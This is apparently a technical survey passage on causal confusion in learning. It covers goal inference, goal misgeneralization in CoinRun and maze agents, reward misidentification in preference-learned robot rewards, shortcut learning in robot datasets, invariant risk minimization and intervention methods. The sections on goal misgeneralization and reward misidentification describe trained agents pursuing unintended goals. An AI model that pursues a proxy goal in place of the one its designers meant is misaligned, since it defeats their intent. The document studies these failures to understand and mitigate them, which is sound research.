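Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only the person's policy, but a real observer can also learn how the person reaches decisions. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. These opposite goals both lead her to call. But she estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behavior in the second, so an observer who saw how she made the estimate could tell which goal she has.

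This requires knowing what the parts of the algorithm represent. In a program, a variable name like "cards" gives a hint, but a brain has no such labels. Asking Alice doesn't avoid the problem. Her answer is part of her behavior, so the indifferent planner reproduces it too. Her answer is evidence about her goal only if we assume people usually know what they want and say so.

More evidence can also change the description lengths. If the code has to describe Alice's brain as well as her actions, a planner and reward that correspond to parts of the brain may take few extra bits to specify. The pedestrian rule similarly lost its 200-bit disadvantage once the code had to describe the camera images. But the brain also determines the policy, so the indifferent pair takes few extra bits too. The reasonable pair's disadvantage would then shrink, but it might still not be the shorter of the two.

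A broader objection is that the argument proves too much. One can also describe the history of the universe as an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists everything that happens, but nobody concludes from this that physicists can't find the laws of nature. The usual reply is that the way one divides the description doesn't matter for prediction. But an assistant keeps the reward and replaces the planner with its own, so the division determines what it does.

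### Goals acquired in training

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward, so there is no need to infer it. But the trained policy can behave as if it had a different goal, if that goal earned the same reward in training. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, but "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level.

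In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

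The agents still collect many coins by accident, because the coin is often in their path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent is better at staying alive. The agent ran straight past coins that were not in its path, so its 59% score doesn't show that it had partly learned to seek the coin.

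"Go right" is only one of several goals that could explain the agents' behaviour. They might instead have learned to go to the wall at the end of each level, where the coin always was. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agents went through it all 114 times they reached it, which fits "go right" better. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. So the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong goals from the same reward.

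In another test, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward never distinguished color from shape, so it isn't clear which choice is wrong.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that are simpler for the network or that provide more frequent feedback. Their "keys and chests" game may show the effect of feedback. Agents were rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. But the researchers didn't measure how simple each goal was, so these experiments show that networks settle on one of the goals that fit training equally well, but not that description length determines which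 one.

They do use a comparison of this kind to test whether a policy has a goal at all. They compute the code length of the agent's path twice, first as the pursuit of some goal and then as the output of an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, the path of a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a code length of 14.1 as the pursuit of a goal and 30 as the output of an arbitrary policy. For a policy that got lost, the lengths were 72 and 69.

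### How often the goals have to differ

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within only the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere. In the maze, however, agents trained with cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner kept heading for the corner unless the region was quite large.

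*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. If rewards are scaled so that the total for each level is between 0 and 1, such a policy loses at most α on average, where α is the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different actions. Training that only gets within ε of the best possible score may therefore stop at this policy if α ≤ ε. With α = 0.01, for example, an agent that never looks for the cheese can still score within 0.01 of the best agent.

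The theorem shows only that training can end this way. The policy it finds depends on the network's inductive biases, which the theorem leaves out. So the team also trained agents in three maze games, varying the share of levels that separated the goals (α) from 0.00001 to 0.1. In two of the games, standard training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough, and much longer training lowered the threshold slightly. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, and Langosco and colleagues had not tested smaller shares.

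Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied training an agent to minimise regret instead, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary shows it more of those levels. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its score after deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

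The practical methods came close to this when the adversary had the best possible score for each level. With those scores, the strongest method learned the right goal at every share above zero that the team tested. But with estimated scores, it did worse than standard training in the keys and chests game. The proof also assumes that the designer can create levels that separate the goals and score them correctly, so it doesn't help if nobody has thought of the difference.

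### Rewards learned from preferences

The reward itself can also be wrong when a system learns it from people. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes this as causal confusion that occurs during reward learning. Developers often show people two examples of behavior, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer behavior B to behavior A as

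e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))),

where r is the total reward the model assigns. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximize r.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. They computed the preferences from a known true reward, so they could check the learned rewards against it. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons.

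| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failed policy higher than the one trained on the true reward, so poor policy training did not cause the low success rates. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the other scored 3.4. The robot had learned to fold its arm and spin because high speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and the policy reached speeds that never appeared in that data.

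The feeding robot shows how a reward model can use the right variable in the wrong way. In most training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two are equal while the spoon is in front of the mouth. Behind the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. Plotted against the spoon's position, the signed difference is a straight line and the distance is a V, so the wrong reward is also simpler if simplicity means having fewer linear pieces. Tien and colleagues attribute the error to the uneven data and did not test whether simplicity contributed.

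The accuracy figures are below 100%, so these are not exact ties, and a better reward model could have fit the comparisons more closely. But accuracy was a poor guide to reward model quality. With noisy preferences, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from fewer comparisons.

Missing information caused similar failures. In a separate feeding experiment, policies succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4.0% when it could not. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed only to learn the goal.

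In the scratching task, success rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. More data, a larger network and full information were not enough. The new input added no information, because the reward model could already have computed it from the other inputs. But it made the correct reward much shorter to describe, as a built-in word for "pedestrian" does for the braking rule.

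## Training data that separate the two models

Recordings can rule out a shortcut only if they include cases where the shortcut and the real cause lead to different actions. In the brake light example, two such frames were enough to rule out the shortcut.

### Cases in which the cues disagree

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, explain why more data of the usual kind do not help, using a robot arm that learns to pick up a cup. In every demonstration, a bowl stands next to the cup. Suppose it is always 10 cm to the left. A linear policy can then move the hand to

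a × (cup position) + b × (bowl position + 10 cm),

and any a and b that add up to 1 fit every demonstration. In general, if the rows of a matrix M are the recorded inputs and W is the correct set of weights, then W + V fits equally well for any V with MV = 0. Another demonstration with the bowl in its usual place adds a row to M, but V gives zero on that row too.

If the demonstrator moves the bowl and the hand still goes exactly to the cup, one demonstration shows that b = 0. With noise, the distance the bowl moves also matters. Suppose the hand typically misses its target by 1 cm. If the bowl moves by 10 cm, one demonstration gives b with a standard error of 0.1. If the bowl moves by only 1 cm, the same precision takes 100 demonstrations.

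A learner that strongly prefers the shortcut needs more than this minimum. Examples are the 31 frames that outweighed a 200-bit gap and the roughly 10% of levels needed in two of the maze games.

### Datasets made of separate parts

Large robot datasets often combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied the largest open one, Open X-Embodiment. Its more than a million episodes cover 182,158 tasks, but its parts have only 165 in common. In a simulated test, they told three policies trained on the dataset to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke instead, a task found only in another part.

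Xing and colleagues model such a dataset as a mixture of sub-datasets. Let u be the factors that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v the irrelevant ones, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent. They measure the correlation in the whole dataset by the normalized mutual information,

2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

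where H is entropy and I(u, v) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. It is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Take two sub-datasets of equal size that share no values of u or v. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an example comes from, and nothing more about the task, so I(u, v) is 1 bit. The entropy of u is its average entropy within the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which sub-dataset it is, and the same holds for v. Substituting these gives

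4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C = 0 and the correlation is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C = 8 and the value is 1/3.

More variety within the sub-datasets does not separate the two models, however. For any C, the viewpoint still gives 1 bit of information about the task, and a task from one sub-dataset never appears from a viewpoint in the other. Variety may still help, because when a sub-dataset has several tasks, the viewpoint no longer determines the action. The policy then has to use the instruction, and once it does, it no longer needs the viewpoint.

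The same calculation shows how more data can make the problem worse. For m equal sub-datasets with nothing in common, the viewpoint gives log₂ m bits of information about the task. With four tasks and four viewpoints in each sub-dataset, the normalized value rises from 0.33 for 2 sub-datasets to 0.70 for 27, the number in the version that Xing and colleagues analyzed.

They also derive an upper bound on the correlation that falls to zero when the sub-datasets share all their values. The bound is wrong when the shared values are more common in one sub-dataset than in the other. Suppose both contain tasks A and B and viewpoints 1 and 2, but the first is 90% task A and 90% viewpoint 1, while the second is 90% task B and 90% viewpoint 2. The bound is zero, but the true value is about 0.32. The overlap still helps because 18% of the examples now pair task A with viewpoint 2 or task B with viewpoint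 1.

### Experiments with viewpoints

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and the instruction names that place. The training data had two sub-datasets, each with its own set of starting places and its own range of viewpoints. At test time, the researchers swapped the viewpoints. People watched videos of the tests and gave each a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the viewpoint in training, 0.5 if its behavior was unclear, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

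The experiments used three policies, including π₀, a strong model already pretrained on large robot datasets. Widening the range of viewpoints in each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, took all three from complete reliance on the viewpoint to some success on the swapped tests. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they learned to do the task properly. Adding more starting places also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the third, which had only images to go by.

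Adding viewpoints can also hurt performance. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, the success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero on the same tests. The normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task is about 0.46 when ten tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints. It rises to 1 when each task has its own viewpoint, because the viewpoint then identifies the task completely.

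In a test on a real robot arm, π₀ learned from 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all filmed by the right. Both bags were on the table every time. The researchers then swapped the cameras and compared two remedies. One added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides. The other used an image model to generate each recording's view from the opposite camera.

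| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object worked best, although the new demonstrations never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. The policy could still have fit all the data by following the instruction for the third object and the camera for the two bags. But that rule is longer than "follow the instruction", whereas "follow the camera" was enough to fit the earlier data. The extra data therefore seem to have worked by making the shortcut more complicated, without ruling it out. Xing and colleagues instead attribute the result to the weaker correlation between viewpoint and task, and they did not test whether the shortcut's added complexity explains it.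 The experiment had only ten trials per condition.

### Learning from several environments

A learner can also use differences between data sources to separate the two models. This assumes that changes elsewhere in a system don't alter the mechanism that produces the target, so a prediction from the target's direct causes should work in the same way in every source. Predictions from other correlates usually change between sources.

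Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, turns this into a test. For every subset of the variables, it fits a regression in each environment and checks whether the errors have the same distribution across environments. It keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. The method is conservative, so it often leaves out real causes. It also has to consider 2^n subsets of n variables, which is over a million for 20 variables and infeasible for the pixels of an image.

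Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example that it cannot handle. A cause X₁ has variance s, the target is Y = X₁ + noise of variance s, and an effect of the target is X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1. In one environment s is 10, and in the other it is 20. The best regression weights are:

| Predictors | Weights when s = 10 | Weights when s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
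| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. But its error variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so invariant causal prediction rejects it. Plain training on the combined data relies mainly on X₂, which predicts Y with a mean squared error of about 1.

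Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the input on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. In its practical form, it trains a predictor Φ to minimize

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²],

where R_e is the error in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment.

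In the example, the best single weight for X₂ on the combined data is 0.968. This is slightly too high for one environment and slightly too low for the other, so the penalty is positive. For Φ = X₁, the penalty is zero in both environments. X₂ predicts so much better that X₁ gives a lower objective than 0.968 X₂ only when λ is above about 36. IRM can therefore reject a cue that fits better than the cause, which a simplicity prior fails to do once there are enough data.

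### The colored-digit test for IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues also designed an image test, similar to the colored-digit task that Marty and colleagues later used. The network again has to decide whether a digit is at least 5, but a random 25% of the labels are flipped. Each image is red or green, and the color matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

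In the combined training data, a model that uses only color is right 85% of the time and needs about 0.61 bits per label. A model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time and needs about 0.81. More data of this kind only strengthen the case for the wrong cue, as in the glare example. Color can be identified as the wrong cue because its reliability differs between the two training environments, while the reliability of shape does not.

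The penalty does not detect a cue that is equally reliable in every environment. If the brake light copies the pedal in every car, the light rule makes no errors in any environment, and a predictor that makes no errors has zero penalty. A large network that has memorized its training data also has zero penalty.

The practical form of IRM can fail even when the cue does vary. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the test to two bits, one for shape and one for color. In one of its examples, shape is wrong 10% of the time in both training environments, while color is wrong 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. With labels of −1 and 1 and squared error, the predictor that ignores color outputs 0.8 times the label that shape indicates. Another predictor multiplies that label by 0.956 when color agrees with shape and by 0.294 when it does not. Both have zero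 penalty, but the one that uses color has a lower average training error, 0.318 compared with 0.36, so IRM selects it. When color becomes wrong 90% of the time, that predictor's error rises to about 0.76, compared with about 0.61 for plain training. All three predictors still choose the class that shape indicates, so using color harms the scores but not the classifications.

### How many environments are enough

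Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments when there are more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and these differ enough from one another. For d = 100, this means more than 199 environments if r = 1 and more than 100 if r = 10. They call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Two are also enough in the example with X₁ and X₂, where the formula asks for more than three. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

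Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, set a weaker goal: a predictor whose error stays below some threshold, such as 30%, in nearly all environments. They assume that the training environments are a random sample of those where the predictor will be used. They make no causal assumptions except that some available predictor does well everywhere. Their learner picks the predictor with the lowest worst-case error over the training environments.

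The number of environments a learner needs depends on how many ways the available predictors can succeed in some environments and fail in others. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every subset, some predictor does well on that subset and clearly badly on the rest. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of environments needed, and these bounds match up to logarithmic factors. If all the environments are similar, the dimension is 1. It is never much larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is.

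If a shortcut fails in 5% of environments, a random sample of 59 environments has a 95% chance of including at least one where it fails. If the shortcut fails in one environment in a thousand, the sample must contain about 3,000 environments to have the same chance.

### Comparisons with plain training

Invariance penalties have a poor record outside tests designed for them. The best-known comparison is DomainBed, a benchmark that two of IRM's four authors published in 2021. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) summarizes the DomainBed result as well-tuned plain training outperforming many specialized methods on image tasks, and notes that later work found similar patterns on other benchmarks.

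IRM can also fail on colored digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to a variant with two colors per label and divided the data into environments in two ways. IRM never did better than plain training, although training on grayscale images worked perfectly. This is expected if the two labels share no colors, because color then reveals the label in every environment.

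The type of change between environments also matters. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds several versions of the colored-digit task. In some, the probability of a label given the image differs between environments. In one, the covariate shift version, that probability stays the same and only the mix of images changes. Plain training already targets the right answer for each image it sees in this version, which leaves less for a penalty to improve.

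Results had changed little by 2026. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares plain training with eight specialized methods, not including IRM, using 7,402 trained networks. The tasks combine inputs such as video and sound. The table gives average accuracy in unseen environments for three of the settings.

| Task | Plain training | Best specialized method | Training on the target environment |
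|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal, a description that fits the sentiment task better than the motor task. The stronger objection is that no method is reliable. The method that did best on kitchen actions did worst on motor faults, where it fell below plain training, and four of the eight methods did worse than plain training on sentiment. The method closest to an invariance penalty trains its features so that the environment cannot be predicted from them. It improved on plain training by 3.2, 1.0 and 0.5 percentage points in the three settings.

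According to *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), one likely reason for the weak results is that an aggressive penalty can also remove features the task needs. The paper also cites evidence that large pretrained models often do well on these benchmarks only because their training data contained similar images. Their scores therefore don't show that a bigger dataset has solved the problem.

### Imbalanced data and saturated shortcuts

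When a dataset contains some cases that contradict the shortcut, a standard remedy is to balance the dataset, for instance by removing examples in which the shortcut works. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a task where balance is the worst choice. They trained small transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was to use only whether the largest number was odd or even.

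Chou and Hoang varied the share of the 16,384 training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer. They counted a run as successful if, at any checkpoint, the network correctly answered all 2,048 test examples in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The table shows the share of 30 runs that succeeded. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer layer that select which inputs to read.

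| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | In 70% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the shortcut becomes saturated. When it works on 90% of the training examples, the network quickly learns it and gets those examples right with high confidence, so they have almost no further effect on the weights. The other 10% keep producing large errors and come to dominate training. A two-layer network has enough capacity to then learn the true rule, while a one-layer network stays with the shortcut. In the largest network, the examples that contradicted the shortcut had about 17 times as much influence on the weights as the rest. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

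The balanced networks failed because they never learned the sum rule, not because they followed the shortcut, which is useless when it is right half the time. Working out whether one number is odd is part of working out whether the sum is odd, so the shortcut may have been a useful first step. That would also fit the results of a variant with three possible answers, where the shortcut is informative if it is right either more or less often than a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. The largest network succeeded in 0% of runs when the shortcut was right 33% of the time, but in 93% of runs when it was right only 15% of the time and in 90% when it was right half the time.

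The effect does not extend very far even among similar tasks:

- With numbers from 0 to 10, the largest network always succeeded on balanced data, so imbalance had nothing to improve.
- In a harder task with three answers, the largest network succeeded in at most 27% of runs, and a network with one layer did better than any with two.
- With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs succeeded at some point, but 15 of those later went back to the shortcut.

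Chou and Hoang did not run the usual balancing methods or test any natural data. Even their most imbalanced dataset had more than 1,600 examples that contradicted the shortcut. Without such examples, nothing would be left to dominate training once the model had fully learned the shortcut, so the effect cannot break an exact tie between the two models.

### Marking what matters

A teacher who knows which features matter can also say so. In CIVIL, the method of Dai and colleagues, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects before demonstrating a task and names the important things aloud. Training then has two stages:

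1. A segmentation model finds the marked and named objects, and the software blacks out the rest of each image. The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its internal representation has to match the markers' positions.
2. A second network learns to produce the same representation from the full images, with the markers edited out. The robot can then work without markers or spoken hints.

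Masking removes the shortcut from the first stage because the policy's input no longer includes the bowl. The second network's input still does. If the bowl is always next to the cup, that network can infer the cup's position from the bowl, and the two models again fit the training data equally well. Dai and colleagues partly address this with optional "play data", extra scenes with the objects in new places and the relevant ones marked, but with no demonstrated actions.

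In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block. The 120 demonstrations showed the block only on the left and right of the table. With the block in the middle, CIVIL almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. CIVIL had also trained on play data with random layouts and known block positions, which gave it an advantage in locating the block, but not in learning what to do with it.

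A study with ten people tested whether the markers are worth the extra time they take. Each person had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, and gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech or about eleven without. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on about seven minutes of the pooled data. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for ordinary behavioral cloning. Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before, so people without that experience might find it harder to choose what to mark.

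The method requires a teacher who knows which features matter and can point them out, but who need not know which irrelevant features might mislead the robot. For the driving policy, marking pedestrians would be enough, even if nobody had thought of the brake light.

### Changing the recorded images

Data augmentation needs the opposite knowledge, because engineers alter something in the recorded inputs that they believe is irrelevant and keep the recorded action. For example, they could edit a driving video so that the brake light is off in half of the frames with braking and on in half of the others. This fills in both missing rows of the original table correctly, but the answers come from the engineers' belief that the brake light does not matter, not from the driver. If they edited the traffic lights in the same way, the policy would learn to ignore traffic lights.

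The generated camera views in the π₀ experiment are an augmentation of this kind. Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between scenes, cutting a banana out of one image and pasting in a watermelon from another. Adding the edited images to the training data made the robot less likely to go for the wrong object, which it had nearly always done without them. They did not test either technique on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment, where the computation required and errors in the generated images could be serious problems.

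The stage at which a policy sees the altered images also seems to matter. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO test with swapped viewpoints. They used altered images, including changes of viewpoint, in pretraining, and then fine-tuned on data in which viewpoint and task were linked. A policy that also learned to predict ordinary features of future images still had a success rate of zero and a shortcut score of 0.65. Predicting features trained to stay the same under the alterations instead raised the success rate to 0.44 and lowered the shortcut score to 0.06. Their full method, which also separates viewpoint and similar factors from the policy's representation of the current image, had a success rate of 0.58 and a shortcut score of 0.05.

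Altered images in pretraining were therefore not enough by themselves. The better method still relies on the same knowledge, since its designers chose which alterations the features should ignore. Kim and colleagues point out that this method does not cover non-visual shortcuts, such as the wording of the instructions or the habits of a particular demonstrator. They also note that a background that is irrelevant in one task can matter in another, so a policy that always ignores it may lose information it needs.

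## Interventions and expert queries that separate the two models

An engineer who edits the brake light out of a video assumes that the driver ignores it. To test that assumption, a mechanic could wire the lamp to a separate switch and turn it on at random times. In ordinary recordings, the lamp and the braking could occur together because the lamp causes the braking, the braking causes the lamp to light, or a hazard causes both. Random timing doesn't depend on hazards or the pedal, so if the driver still brakes more often when the lamp is on, the lamp must be affecting the driver.

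If the driver doesn't brake more often, the lamp has no effect on braking. The experiment can't show whether braking affects the lamp, because the switch has cut the lamp off from its usual causes.

### How many experiments a causal graph needs

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many such experiments it takes to find every arrow among N variables. What an experiment reveals about a pair of variables depends on which of them the experimenter randomizes:

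- Randomizing one of the two shows whether that one directly causes the other.
- Randomizing neither shows whether a direct link exists, but often not its direction.
- Randomizing both shows nothing about the link between them.

Each pair of variables therefore needs two informative experiments. The experimenter can randomize each variable in turn, or randomize one variable in one experiment and neither in the other.

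If the experimenter can randomize only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables when N is at least three. In the worst case, fewer are not enough, even if the experimenter plans each experiment after seeing the results of the previous ones.

Randomizing many variables at once is much faster. Suppose eight variables are labeled in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomizes exactly one of the two. All three experiments randomize variable 111, so they can't reveal arrows into it. A fourth experiment, which only observes the variables passively, can reveal them. With seven variables, the label 111 is unused, and three experiments are enough. For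 N variables, the number of experiments is log₂ N + 1, rounded down.

If the experimenter can randomize at most k variables at once, and k is less than half of N, the number is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k.

For 64 variables, this means 63 experiments if each randomizes one variable, 19 if each can randomize up to eight, and 7 if each can randomize any number.

These counts assume no hidden common causes, feedback loops, or sampling bias. They also assume faithfulness and enough data from each experiment to reveal every independence exactly, so a single experiment may require thousands of trials.

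Imitation is an easier problem because an action can't affect an observation that came before it, so we only need to learn which inputs affect the action. A single experiment that randomized all the inputs independently would show this, given enough trials. For the braking rules, that means showing the driver all four combinations of pedestrian and light. But nobody can randomize pedestrians on a real road, and a camera image isn't divided into a few variables that an experimenter can set.

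### One network for every choice of inputs

De Haan and colleagues designed a method for finding the right inputs with few interventions. Suppose the observation X has n features, and let G be a list of n bits, where a 1 means that the feature affects the expert's action. There are 2^n such lists, too many to train a network for each. Instead, one network f represents them all:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

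The symbol ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature, which sets every excluded feature to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish an excluded feature from one whose value is zero. At each training step, the software draws G at random and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining features. After training, choosing a G gives a policy that uses only the features G includes.

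In the brake light example, the network contains four policies. One uses the pedestrian, one uses the light, one uses both, and one uses neither and can only estimate how often the driver brakes. The first three fit the recordings equally well.

One way to choose among the policies is to ask the expert. The researchers run the policies, collect the states they reach, and compute for each state

D(X) = the average over G of KL(π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X)),

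where π_mix is the average of all the policies. They then ask the expert what to do in the states with the highest D, and score each G by how well its policy predicts the answers. If the pedestrian rule and the light rule were the only candidates, each 99% confident, D would be zero on every recorded frame and about 0.92 bits on a frame with a pedestrian and no light.

The average also includes policies that fit the recordings badly, such as the one that receives neither cue. These policies disagree with the others even on ordinary braking frames, so the expert may be asked about some states where the answer is already clear.

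The alternative is to run π_G for a whole episode and record the total reward. This requires a score for each episode but no expert.

Thirty features give about a billion possible lists, so the method can't test them one by one. Instead, it fits a linear regression with only 31 coefficients to predict the score of G from its bits. It then draws new lists, favoring features associated with good scores, and keeps the most probable list. This assumes the score is roughly the sum of the features' separate contributions.

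### Results on control tasks and games

In MountainCar and Hopper, ordinary cloning failed because the policies could see the previous action. When de Haan and colleagues scored candidates by reward, tens of episodes were enough to approach the performance of a policy that never saw the previous action, and the selected features were the true causes.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) took about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because GAIL does not use the reward. GAIL runs the policy and trains it until its behavior resembles the expert's. Its learning curves were about the same with and without the previous action, presumably because a policy that only repeats itself soon stops behaving like the expert.

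For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, using a network trained to make each number describe a separate aspect of the scene. Scoring candidates by reward then removed the harm from the previous-action symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. GAIL never rose above chance on these games.

Expert queries also found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper, but they were ineffective on Atari. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. This fits their earlier result in Pong, where the policy that better predicted the expert's actions earned less reward.

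The method also depends on having separate features, because removing a mixed feature discards part of a real cause along with part of the misleading cue. To test this, the researchers rotated the three MountainCar inputs (position, speed and previous action) so that each new feature mixed all three. After 30 episodes, the reward was −137 with separate features and −145 with mixed ones. After 20 expert queries, it was −140 with separate features and −165 with mixed ones.

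One variant started with a simplicity prior that favored lists with fewer causes. It helped in the early MountainCar episodes but made little or no difference on Hopper. The interventions provided enough evidence that the prior hardly mattered.

### Asking about every state the learner reaches

DAgger, described earlier, collects expert labels for the states the learner reaches and retrains the learner on them. It does not need separate features or a list of possible causes.

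Suppose the learner starts with the light rule and drives for 1,000 frames, 100 of them with a pedestrian ahead. It never brakes, so the light is off in all 100. The expert labels these frames "brake", which supplies the first missing combination, a pedestrian with the light off. If the learner then adopts (P OR L), it stays stopped after the next pedestrian has gone, and the expert's "do not brake" labels supply the second, no pedestrian with the light on. The learner's mistakes have now produced both rows missing from the original table, so only the pedestrian rule fits all the labels.

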